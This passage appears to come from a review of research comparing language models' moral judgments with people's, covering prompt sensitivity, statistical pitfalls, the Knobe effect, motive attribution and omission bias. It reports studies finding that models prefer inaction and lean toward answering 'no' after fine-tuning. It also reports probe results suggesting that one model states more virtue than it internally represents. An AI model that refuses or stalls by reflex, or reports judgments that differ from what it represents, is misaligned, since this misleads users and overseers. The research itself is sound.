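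Some of this instability is harmless. Llama 3.1 70B changed its choice in 16 percent of comparisons on average when the two groups differed only in species, and in 70 percent when they differed only in gender. A model with no preference between saving a man and saving a woman need not choose the same way every time. Instability is a problem for a measured weight if the researcher treats a preference for a label or position as a preference about the story. Presenting each pair in both orders and averaging, as Shaw and colleagues did, removes most of this error. Preferences for particular words are harder to remove. In the mirrored deer story, a model that tends to answer "no" looks as if it prefers inaction.

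van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested longer and more realistic stories. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, all models from 2024 or 2025, could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. Importantly, van Nuenen and Sachdeva also asked each question again without changing anything, which shows how many verdicts change by chance.

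| Change | Verdicts that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| None, same prompt again | 8.3 |
| Small edits, such as a different place or time of day | 7.5 |
| An added remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8 |
| Story retold from another point of view or without the forum's language | 24.3 |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8 |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt, the standing instructions before a conversation | 22.5 |
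| No instructions, only the story | 55.0 |

Small edits changed no more verdicts than chance did. Moving the instructions changed far more, although it gave the models no new information about the story. However, the last three rows of the table are not quite comparable with the top rows, because they come from a smaller sample with equal numbers of four verdicts. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and those were the most stable. The smaller sample therefore has a larger share of borderline cases.

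The last row also includes errors in classifying the answers. Without instructions, models gave advice rather than verdicts, and another model had to sort the advice into the five categories. Two people who sorted 100 answers into these categories agreed on only 66. But the share of verdicts that put the narrator alone at fault fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent, a drop that looks too large to be a classification error. A researcher who wants to know how a chatbot judges its users' behavior would get very different answers from a questionnaire and from ordinary conversation.

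Four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts overall.

Shaw and colleagues put an irrelevant passage or picture before the moral question. A model might read about a foul smell, a pleasant picnic or getting ready for work, and then have to choose whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. In clear-cut cases like this, unpleasant passages lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of following the moral rule by more than 30 percentage points on average. Unpleasantness accounts for only part of that drop, because pleasant and neutral passages lowered the probability too. Compared with neutral passages, the largest average drop for any model was a little over 10 points. For GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, most of the effects were not statistically significant.

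Researchers can still measure the weights. If moving the instructions makes a model half a point harsher on all eight versions of Nina's story, every weight stays the same. The weights change only if the new prompt affects some versions more than others, as the new labels did for Llama 2. Counting changed verdicts cannot distinguish these cases. A better method is to run all eight versions under several prompts, estimate the weights separately for each prompt, and report the range. If intent has a weight of 3.1 under one prompt and 2.8 under another, the result is reliable, but if the weights are 3.1 and 0.9, a single figure would be misleading.

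### What a correlation hides

Suppose people and a model rate how wrong Nina's behavior was in each of the eight versions, and both give the mildest version a 1. For people, bad intent adds 3 points, lying instead of staying silent adds 1, and losing the contract adds 1. For the model, bad intent also adds 3 points, but lying adds nothing and losing the contract adds 2.

| Intent | Act type | Outcome | People | Model |
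|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Silence | Good | 1 | 1 |
| Good | Silence | Bad | 2 | 3 |
| Good | Lie | Good | 2 | 1 |
| Good | Lie | Bad | 3 | 3 |
| Bad | Silence | Good | 4 | 4 |
| Bad | Silence | Bad | 5 | 6 |
| Bad | Lie | Good | 5 | 4 |
| Bad | Lie | Bad | 6 | 6 |

The two columns have the same average, 3.5, and the same range, and they never differ by more than a point. Their correlation is about 0.92. Yet whether Nina lied has no effect on this model's answers, and luck has twice as much effect on them as it has on people's.

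In a balanced design like this one, the correlation can be calculated from the weights. Multiplying people's weight by the model's for each factor and adding the results gives 3×3 + 1×0 + 1×2 = 11. The squared weights add up to 11 for people and 13 for the model, so the correlation is 11 divided by the square root of 11×13, or 0.92. Intent contributes most to this correlation because it has the largest weight for both. Even a model that weighed only intent, with weights of 3, 0 and 0, would have a correlation of 0.90 with people.

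The overall size of the weights also doesn't affect the correlation. If the model's weights were 6, 2 and 2, twice people's weights, and the scale were long enough to fit them, its correlation with people would still be exactly 1. The correlation would also be 1 if the model rated every story three points more harshly than people did.

Real comparisons often include stories that differ far more than these eight. If a set ranges from rescuing a child to torturing one, almost any judge will put the stories in roughly the same order, and the correlation will be high however the judge handles finer distinctions. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study led by Matthew Grizzard, which used 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations and ratings from 940 people. Ratings from two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o,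 correlated highly with people's average ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

The models also gave many situations identical scores. One used nine different values for the 60 situations and the other sixteen, while the human averages took 57. Averages over many people rarely coincide, so some of this difference is expected. Still, a model that uses so few values may give two versions of a story the same score, and a researcher may then wrongly conclude that the factor that differs between them has no weight.

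Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found a similar problem in an experiment that varied only the type of act. A doctor learns of fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the doctor's moral character from 1 to 6. In the main comparison, each model's average ratings of the four versions correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95. But four averages are very few for a correlation, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 even though it rated silence and going to the newspaper almost the same (4.09 and 4.08), missing a contrast the story was meant to test.

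Reporting the fraud instead of staying silent raised people's ratings of the doctor's character by 1.23 points and the models' ratings by 0.62 to 2.61 points. People rated a doctor who reported the fraud as no keener to help others than one who stayed silent (a change of −0.01 points), but all five models rated the reporting doctor as keener, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. Researchers who looked only at the correlations for character would have missed both differences.

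### Estimating the weights

Researchers can compare the weights directly by fitting one regression to the ratings of both people and the model:

rating = b0 + b1·I + b2·A + b3·O + M·(d0 + d1·I + d2·A + d3·O)

I, A and O stand for intent, act type and outcome. Each is −½ in the better version and +½ in the worse one. M is 0 for a person's rating and 1 for a model's. b1, b2 and b3 are people's weights in points, and d1, d2 and d3 are the model's weights minus people's. d0 is how much harsher the model is overall. In the example of Nina, d0 and d1 are 0, d2 is −1 and d3 is +1, so the model gives act type one point less weight than people do and outcome one point more.

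Most recent studies use a mixed-effects regression, which also accounts for some stories being worse than others and some people judging more harshly than others. This matters for models because repeated answers to the same story are not independent evidence. A thousand answers about Nina give a very precise estimate of how the model judges Nina, but the researcher needs more stories to learn whether it would treat outcomes the same way when judging a nurse or a driver.

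The equation above leaves out interactions. Suppose one judge counts a lost contract as two points against Nina when she lied and none when she stayed silent, while another counts it as one point in both cases. The outcome has an average weight of 1 for both judges. The regression can distinguish them only if it includes the product A·O, and it can show whether people and models differ in this respect only if it also includes M·A·O.

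In human data, the effect of intent, act or outcome can depend on other conditions. In *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, a test of the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, good intentions and good consequences made people's judgments more favorable when the deed was good, but neither seemed to make any difference when the deed was bad. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, participants judged drivers from either a text or an audiovisual simulation. People who read the text rated good deeds 1.37 points lower than bad ones, while people who watched the simulation rated them 1.66 points higher. These opposite effects nearly cancelled out, so the average difference between good and bad deeds was only 0.14 points and not statistically significant.

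Models reproduce interactions between factors less reliably than main effects, which are the average effects of single factors. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), simulated participants repeated published media experiments and reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 27 percent of the interactions. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) cites a later replication of 156 experiments, in which models reproduced 73 to 81 percent of main effects and 46 to 63 percent of interactions. Part of the gap probably comes from the original studies, since interactions need larger samples and often fail to replicate with people too. But a model that matches people's average weights for intent, act and outcome may still combine them differently.

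*MoCa* (2023) is the best-known attempt to estimate weights for both people and models. Nie, Zhang and colleagues took 62 moral stories from four published papers, had experts mark which factors each story contained, and collected 25 yes-or-no answers per story from people on whether the deed was permissible. For each factor, they computed an average marginal component effect, which is the share of "yes" answers for stories with a given feature minus the share for stories with its opposite. For models, they used the probability of "yes" where it was available.

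Agreement was low even for the closest model, GPT-4, which matched people on 41.9 percent of the moral stories when Nie and colleagues sorted answers into "yes," "no" and "ambiguous." In the comparison of weights, people were less likely to permit harm that required personal force, such as pushing someone, and only GPT-4 and ChatGPT shared this tendency. People were also more willing to permit acts that saved the person acting, while GPT-4 and ChatGPT favored acts that benefited others. No model was clearly more willing to permit harm as a side effect than harm as a means.

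The study also shows that a higher agreement score can mean little. An automatic search found that adding "James is a consequentialist" to the prompt raised one GPT-3.5 model's agreement with people on the moral stories from 32.3 to 40.4 percent. But on the unambiguous stories, the model's score for separating "yes" cases from "no" cases fell from 0.67 to 0.46, just below the 0.5 expected by chance.

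All of these models are now outdated, and the method has a weakness that newer studies should avoid. Subtracting averages isolates a factor only if the other features of the stories are balanced. Nie and colleagues used stories from different papers, so stories with personal force may also have differed in how many people died or how the writer described them. A similar imbalance may have affected their result for means and side effects. OffTheRails varied that distinction within each scenario, and GPT-4 judged harm less permissible as a means than as a side effect. The two studies also used different stories and answer formats, so balance may not be the only reason their results differed.

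No published study seems to have tested language models on every combination of intent, act type and outcome. OffTheRails comes close by varying three factors, but the harm always happens in its stories, so they can't show whether good or bad luck changes a model's judgments. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on language models* (2025) estimated nine weights for many models, including those for the number of lives saved, obeying the law and swerving. But its dilemmas concern a car with failed brakes, and nobody in them has good or bad intentions.

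Dubljević and colleagues' study and *Morality on the road* both include human ratings for every combination of agent, deed and consequence. Their stories would be easy to give to models, though they may be in the models' training data. Until someone runs such an experiment, the weights for intent, act type and outcome have to come from separate studies that use different stories, questions and models. Those studies can show that a model gives a factor more or less weight than people do, but they are much weaker evidence about which of the three factors it weights most.

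### Why effect sizes mislead

Psychologists often report the size of an effect as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers around them. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare experiments that used different scales. Cohen's d works badly for comparing people with models, because a model's answers to one question usually vary much less than people's.

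The rewording experiment by Schröder and colleagues provides a good example. In one item, someone copies a classmate's answer sheet for an exam. In the reworded version, he copies the classmate's notes. The ratings ran from −4 to +4, with standard deviations in parentheses:

| Judge | Answer sheet | Notes | Change in points | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −2.24 (1.71) | −1.27 (2.35) | 0.97 | 0.47 |
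| GPT-4o-mini | −3.80 (0.17) | −2.37 (0.30) | 1.43 | 5.9 |

The model's rating changed about one and a half times as much as people's when measured in points, but about twelve times as much when measured in Cohen's d. On the item about the village elder's beard, GPT-4o-mini's rating barely moved, but its answers varied so little that the change amounts to a d of about 0.65, which most psychologists would call a medium effect.

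People's answers vary mostly because people disagree, while a model's answers to an identical prompt vary because of random sampling. Lowering the temperature reduces this variation, so it can increase d without changing the model's average judgment much. Reporting the weights in scale points avoids this problem. If researchers need a standardized figure, they can divide both differences by the human spread, which gives 0.47 for people and 0.70 for the model in the exam example.

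Statistical significance has a similar problem, since almost any difference becomes significant when the answers vary little and there are many samples. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews the replication of 156 experiments and reports that, depending on the model, up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in models. Low variance is probably part of the reason, but effects that do exist in people also tend to be larger in models.

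Ratings at the end of the scale cause the opposite error and make real weights look small. In Wu and Dreher's experiment, between 45 and 71 percent of each model's responses gave the maximum score on all three questions about the doctor's sense of duty. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same score every time in two of the four versions. If a model already rates Nina's spiteful lie 7 out of 7, a lost contract can't raise the rating. The outcome will seem to matter only when her intent was good, and the regression will show an interaction caused by the scale's upper limit. A longer scale or milder stories can prevent this.

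Giving the model different personas does not reliably restore the missing variety. Wu and Dreher ran each model with 200 personas per version, matched to the human samples in age, gender and student status. An age difference of almost sixteen years changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points, and usually by less than 0.10. But in MoCa, agreement with people on the moral stories varied by more than 18 percentage points between the best and worst personas. Those personas had descriptions such as "a liberal activist," which suggest opinions more directly than age or gender does.

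### Which people to compare with

The weights measured for "people" depend on which people were studied. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, ran the ten-community comparison that Kupfer and colleagues cite. They read stories to 322 people in Los Angeles, a Ukrainian village and eight small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers. In the stories, someone hit another person, poisoned a well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. Different versions varied whether the act was deliberate or accidental, or whether the person had a reason to do it or to avoid it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

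Across all ten societies, bad intent raised the odds of a judgment one step harsher about fivefold. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that harsher judgments were five times as likely. Intent mattered most for theft, where it multiplied the odds by 20, and least for the food taboo, where it multiplied them by 1.5. That fits the older finding that intent counts for less in purity violations. But the societies differed most in how they treated theft and least in how they treated the taboo.

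Intent counted most in the two Western communities, but it had no significant overall effect on Yasawa, an island in Fiji, or among the Himba in southern Africa. The study had only about 32 people per society, so this result doesn't show that intent counts for nothing there. Dan Sperber also argues that the study's theory and methods have serious weaknesses, in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (Cognition and Culture).

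The result for Yasawa has some independent support. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* describes a later experiment in which indigenous Fijians on the island judged accidental harm more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. Yasawa has a norm against speculating about other people's reasons. Drawing attention to the characters' thoughts affected the islanders' judgments more than those of the other groups. Perhaps the islanders don't usually consider thoughts when judging an act, even though they can.

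A model that gives intent a large weight could match people in Los Angeles and differ greatly from people on Yasawa, so anyone who claims that it weighs intent "as people do" needs to say which people. A second human sample shows how much two groups of people differ from each other. Wu and Dreher's two samples differed by about a third of a point in how strongly they thought duty motivated the doctor. Across all ratings, the models typically differed from people by 1.1 to 1.4 points.

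## What models do with intent

Judging people by their intent means first working out what they wanted or expected, then giving that weight in the verdict. A single rating of wrongness or blame can't separate these two steps. If a model rates Nina's spiteful lie too mildly, it may have missed the spite, or noticed it and given it little weight. Most of the evidence on recent models concerns what they infer about motives, and much less concerns how far those inferences affect their verdicts.

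### The chairman's side effect

The classic test of how people infer intent is a pair of stories that the philosopher Joshua Knobe published in 2003. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about harming the environment and only wants profit. The program starts, and the environment suffers. The other story is the same except that the program helps the environment, which the chairman doesn't care about either. Of Knobe's readers, 82 percent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 percent said that he helped it intentionally, even though his attitude to the side effect seems identical in both stories.

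Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, gave the stories to four models of that year and collected 100 answers from each. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 always called the harm intentional and never called the help intentional, even though the researchers had chosen high temperatures to get more varied answers. Llama 2 Chat 70B showed the same tendency more weakly.

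Each model also rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 gave more of both than people did. When asked about intent, Claude 2.1 distinguished the two stories completely, more than people did, but its ratings of blame and praise differed less between them than people's did.

For twenty years, most of the human figures came from small groups of volunteers. Knobe had asked 78 people in a Manhattan park. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put a slightly shortened version to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found a much wider gap:

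| Judges | Called the harm intentional (%) | Called the help intentional (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors to a Manhattan park, 2003 | 82 | 23 |
| Random sample in Germany | 90.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 | 100 | 0 |

The gap is 41 percentage points larger in the three models than among Knobe's participants, and 17 points larger than among the German participants. Some of what looked peculiar to models in 2023 may therefore have come from the choice of human sample, although the two human studies also differ in country, language and wording.

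The percentages also mean different things for people and models. In Germany, roughly one person in ten disagreed with the majority about each story, while the hundred model answers all came from a single model, GPT-4. Those answers show that the model shares the human asymmetry, but give little indication of how strong the asymmetry is.

The German survey also shows how much people differ. Other things being equal, the gap was 10.7 points wider among managers than among non-managers, and 20.3 points narrower among first-generation immigrants than among people without a migration background. For native-born women in managerial jobs with no religious affiliation, the statistical model predicts 96.6 percent for harm and 1.3 percent for help, which is close to the answers of the three unanimous models. For religious first-generation immigrant men with young children, it predicts 71.2 and 42.9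 percent. The survey included too few people with either combination of traits to check these predictions well.

People who thought the chairman had acted intentionally also judged him more strongly. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated his blame for harming the environment at 5.34, while those who thought the harm unintentional rated it at 3.70. The corresponding praise ratings for helping the environment were 3.90 and 2.32. Blame exceeded praise by 2.74 points overall and by about 1.4 points among people who gave the same answer about intent, so about half of the difference remains when people agree about intent. The other half might not come from intent either, because people answered the blame question first and may have adjusted their view of the chairman's intent to fit.

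Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, wrote eight harm scenarios and eight help scenarios, gave each to 26 of 416 Iranian students, and found the Knobe effect in none of them. Groups of 26 could miss a modest difference, but a gap as wide as the German one would have been hard to miss. The stories and the readers were both new, so either could explain the result. Tests of models on new side-effect stories therefore need human answers to the same stories, because people may not show the usual gap.

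New stories are useful because the chairman story is so famous that a model may have learned the standard answer along with it. *OffTheRails* avoided this problem, and in its stories people and models both rated harm as more intended when it was a means than when it was a side effect. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) used 80 scenarios and found a Knobe effect that was weak in base models and stronger after fine-tuning.

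### Kinder motives

The chairman says what he cares about. Usually, people have to guess. In the whistleblowing experiment by Wu and Dreher, nothing in the story explains why the doctor reports a colleague's fraudulent billing or keeps quiet about it. Participants rated twelve statements about his motives, three for each of four kinds: duty, helping others, self-interest, and hostility, meaning a wish to harm or humiliate others or make them look bad. The table shows how many points each rating changed, on a six-point scale, when he reported the fraud instead of staying silent:

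| Rating | People | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

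All five models broadly reproduced people's ranking of the doctor's character, but not their mixed view of his motives. People rated him more dutiful and less selfish, but also more hostile, when he reported the fraud than when he stayed silent. Three of the models rated him slightly less hostile when he reported it, and all five rated him keener to help. Averaged over all versions of the story, the models rated his wish to help 1.13 points higher than people did, his sense of duty 0.70 points higher, his hostility 1.07 points lower and his self-interest 0.91 points lower.

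The figures in the human column are rough because they come from only 125 people. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.28 to 1.05 for hostility and from −0.50 to 0.48 for helping others. Even so, every model's figure for helping others is above the top of the human interval.

Newer models differ from people in the same direction. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave the same statements to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 in October 2026. When the doctor reported the fraud, all four models rated him as more eager to help than people did, by 0.59 to 1.59 points on a six-point scale, depending on the model and on where he reported it. They also rated him as less self-interested, by 0.10 to 1.46 points, and less hostile, by 0.08 to 1.71. Their ratings of duty were within 0.4 points of people's except when he went to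 the newspaper, when they were 0.47 to 1.21 points higher. Three of the models answered without reasoning first, and Opus reasoned only briefly, so longer reasoning might change these results.

The models do not always judge more kindly than people do. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model that Wu and Shi studied in more detail, rated the silent doctor lower than people did for all four motives, including the two good ones.

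Rating scales present motives that the judge might not otherwise have considered. Wu and Shi therefore also compared free-text answers, using a similar story about Stephan, an insurance company employee whose colleagues mislead customers. In an earlier study, 201 people had explained in their own words why Stephan acted as he did. Gemma 4 completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version of the story.

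Depending on the version, 8.5 to 16.3 percent of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, compared with at most 1 percent of Gemma's. When Stephan reported the problem inside the company, 87 percent of Gemma's answers mentioned concern for others, compared with 49 percent of people's. When he reported it internally or to the regulator, people mentioned duty in 72 to 74 percent of their answers and Gemma did in 35 percent.

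When one added sentence gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, between 55 and 93 percent of Gemma's answers mentioned a hostile motive. A sentence of the same length about moving an armchair left the share at 0 to 7 percent. Gemma can therefore attribute malice readily, but it needs a reason in the text, while some people think of one themselves. Nobody asked people about the version with the grudge, so it is unclear whether Gemma reacts to it more or less strongly than they would.

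### Does the model notice malice and keep quiet about it?

A model that never mentions malice might not infer any, or it might infer malice without mentioning it, perhaps because its training discouraged it from accusing people. Its answers would look the same either way. Wu and Shi tried to distinguish the two cases with linear probes, simple formulas that estimate one property of a text from a model's internal activity while it processes the text.

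They trained a probe for each motive on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differed only in why the person acted. They then applied the probes to Gemma 4 at the moment when it was about to rate the doctor, and put the readings and the ratings on a common scale. A value of 1 corresponds to texts that state the motive outright, and 0 to texts that state an opposing one. For helping others, the opposing motive is self-interest, and for duty, it is hostility. These are the values when the doctor reported the fraud to the clinic's compliance office:

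| Motive | Internal reading | Rating given |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Helping others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Hostility | 0.10 | −0.02 |

For the two bad motives, the readings and ratings were both close to zero, and the small differences between them were not statistically significant. For the two good motives, the ratings were well above the readings. Wu and Shi conclude that the model barely represents malice in the doctor and reports more virtue than it represents. If they are right, adjusting the model's answers could correct the overstated virtue but could not make the model represent malice.

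The evidence is better for hostility than for self-interest. When the story gave the doctor a reason to resent his colleague, the probe's reading for hostility rose by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20, so the probe can detect a motive that the story only implies. A sentence that made the two doctors rivals for a job raised the self-interest rating by 0.50 but the probe's reading by only 0.03. The probe may therefore miss self-interest that is only implied, which makes its near-zero reading for the original story weaker evidence that the model represented no such motive. Even for hostility, a low reading doesn't rule out suspicion, which could be represented elsewhere in the model.

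Wu and Shi also altered the model's internal activity as it answered, shifting it towards the pattern typical of texts about hostile people. At the right strength, the shift brought the model's average ratings of hostility and self-interest almost exactly to people's level. But it also raised the rating for helping others from 0.53 points above people's to 0.78 above. They found no single shift that reproduced the human mix of motives. All of this comes from one model with 12 billion parameters. The larger Claude models give similar ratings, but outside researchers can't inspect their internal activity to see whether the cause is the same.

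### From motive to verdict

A model may rate an agent's motive as people do and still not rate the agent's character lower when the motive is bad. Wu and Dreher tested this by examining how ratings of motive and character were related. Among people who read the same version and gave the same ratings for the other three motives, each extra point of rated hostility went with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower. In most of the models, the corresponding change was between −0.07 and +0.01 points. The difference from people was statistically significant for four of the five models and fell just short of significance for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

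These numbers are small even for people. A five-point rise in hostility, from the lowest rating to the highest, would go with a loss of only about 0.7 points of character. The difference between people and models is also more robust for some models than for others. Wu and Dreher repeated the analysis many times on random subsets that equalized the sample sizes. The difference stayed significant in more than 99 percent of repetitions for DeepSeek V3 and gpt-oss-120b, but in only 75 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 59 percent for GPT-4o.

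This correlation is not a weight in the sense used so far, because nobody varied the doctor's hostility. Each participant rated both his motive and his character in the same set of answers. Someone who dislikes whistleblowers may rate him as hostile and as a bad person without inferring either from the other, or may decide first that he is a bad person and attribute hostility to him for that reason. The models' ratings also cluster near the top of the scale, which can distort the coefficients, especially for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

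To measure how much weight models give to motive, a researcher would have to state the motive in the story and ask about character. Wu and Shi have already written most of the material, including sentences that give the doctor a grudge, a rivalry or a professional duty, but they asked only about motives. Asking both people and models the character questions from the earlier experiment would show how many points a grudge takes off each group's rating of the doctor's character. Until someone does this, the claim that malice lowers models' ratings of character less than it lowers people's remains plausible but untested.

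### Accidents and failed attempts

The clearest test of how intent affects moral judgment compares accidental harm with attempted harm. In Young and Saxe's allergy stories, people rated a failed attempt to poison someone as much more wrong than an accidental poisoning. Someone who judged only by harm would rate the accident as worse, while someone who judged only by intent would rate failed and successful attempts as equally wrong.

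No published study seems to have run this comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is a benchmark in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which covers accidents but not failed attempts. Some of its stories come from psychological research and vary what each person knew. In one, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader picks one knowing that workers are cleaning it. The general doesn't know about the workers, who are injured. The model then rates how responsible each person is and how much each should be blamed, as "no," "low," "medium" or "high." In another set of stories, similar to the peanut dinner, someone orders a dish for a companion who turns out to be allergic to it.

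Two experts in social psychology supplied the human answers, and Yu and colleagues kept the 7,639 questions on which they agreed. Of 32 models, Grok-4.3 matched the experts most often, on 58 percent of questions. The experts had practised with a written guide to the four labels, so part of the gap may come from models placing the boundaries between labels, such as "low" and "medium", differently. Boundaries can't explain the whole gap, because they don't affect how the people within a story are ranked, and Grok-4.3's rankings correlated only moderately with the experts' (0.63).

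An accuracy score doesn't show whether the models gave too much or too little weight to what people knew, and the benchmark's definitions make this harder to work out. "Intention" means only that the person did the act deliberately, whether or not they wanted the result. "Foreknowledge" covers both people who knew what would happen and those who merely should have known. By these definitions, a host who knowingly serves peanuts to an allergic guest and one who carelessly forgets to ask about allergies could get the same labels, though most people would judge them very differently. Every story also ends badly, so the benchmark includes no failed attempts to cause harm.

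Yu and colleagues also altered the internal activity of five small open models (1 to 8 billion parameters). Strengthening the pattern associated with deliberate action made all five assign more responsibility and blame, and weakening it had the opposite effect. Changing the pattern for foreknowledge affected both judgments in the two Llama models but reliably affected only responsibility in the two Qwen models. Cushman found that belief mattered more than desire or outcome when people assigned blame, so the Qwen result may reflect a real difference from people. The evidence is weak, though, because the test required the answer to change in the predicted direction on more than half of the questions, and a real but modest effect could fail it.

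Medical stories provide stronger evidence about knowledge. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), nearly all of 19 model configurations reacted more than people did to whether a patient had known that a habit could damage the kidneys. Together with the free-text answers about Stephan, this suggests that models respond strongly to a state of mind that the story spells out, but rarely add a bad one that it leaves out. If so, a researcher could find that a model gives intent too much weight or too little, depending on whether the stories state it. The idea still needs a direct test, with the same motive stated in one version of a story and only implied in another.

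### Carelessness

When someone causes harm by accident, the verdict often depends on whether they took enough care. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) tested what models count as carelessness by repeating an experiment by the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger. The experiment uses stories about four accidents that happened after someone skipped a precaution. The versions differ in whether 90 percent or 10 percent of people take the precaution, and in whether the protection it gives is worth the cost. Participants judge whether the person was negligent and rate their own confidence, and the two answers are combined into a score on a 21-point scale.

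American legal textbooks teach that cost should matter most and that common practice is only a guide. Jaeger's 99 participants judged the other way round. Skipping a common precaution instead of a rare one added 4.98 points of negligence, while skipping a cheap one instead of an expensive one added 1.11, which was not statistically significant. Arbel ran the experiment on seven models of 2025, among them GPT-5 Chat, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with and without instructions to play a particular person:

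| Judge | Precaution common instead of rare | Precaution cheap instead of expensive |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.98 | 1.11 |
| Models playing a person | 9.71 | 4.41 |
| Models without a persona | 8.50 | 6.75 |

Common practice mattered more than cost for both people and models, and Arbel treats this shared order as the main result. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to reverse the order when given personas. But the models' weights were far from people's. With personas, common practice had about twice the effect it had on people, and cost had about four times the effect. Common practice mattered about 4.5 times as much as cost for people, 2.2 times as much for models with personas, and only 1.3 times as much for models without them.

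Arbel offers two explanations for the large effect of cost. The models may have learned the textbook rule, or people may care about cost too and the original experiment was too small to show it. The second explanation can account for only part of the gap, because the 95 percent interval for the human effect ends at 2.56 points, well below the models' 4.41. The design may have contributed to the difference in the effect of common practice, because each person judged all four accidents, while each model judged every accident in a new conversation. The syphilis experiment showed that such a change in design can alter how much weight a factor receives.

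The averages also hide large differences between models. Mistral Medium came closest to people overall, with effects of 7.42 points for common practice and 1.69 for cost. DeepSeek R1 reacted far more strongly than people to both factors, as did GPT-5 Chat to common practice and Gemini 2.5 Pro to cost. Giving the models personas brought the effect of cost closer to people's but moved the effect of common practice further away.

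## What models do with the type of act

Most research on how models treat the type of act is about omission bias. People show this bias when they judge a host who serves peanuts to the allergic cousin more harshly than one who says nothing while the cousin takes them himself. Fewer studies compare other kinds of acts, such as pulling a switch with pushing a man, or obeying a rule with breaking it.

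### Doing nothing and saying "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In Study 1, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans answered 22 dilemmas. Thirteen of these, such as one about medically assisted suicide, set the greater good against a moral rule. The other nine, such as one about saving water during a drought, set the greater good against self-interest.

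On the moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that this was true whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule, so respect for rules can't explain this preference. On the problems about self-interest, the models were more altruistic than people.

Study 2, with 474 new participants, used reworded versions of the dilemmas. The models again preferred inaction, and most also leaned towards answering "no," so they reversed their advice when the question was reversed. People did this much less. Study 3 compared the models with 491 people on everyday dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used, and found both tendencies again. Study 4 links both tendencies to fine-tuning.

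404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on the Reddit dilemmas, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. On questions about helping others, the models were more altruistic than people only when altruism meant doing nothing. In those cases the models chose the altruistic option 99.25 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for people. When altruism meant acting, both people and models chose it about half the time.

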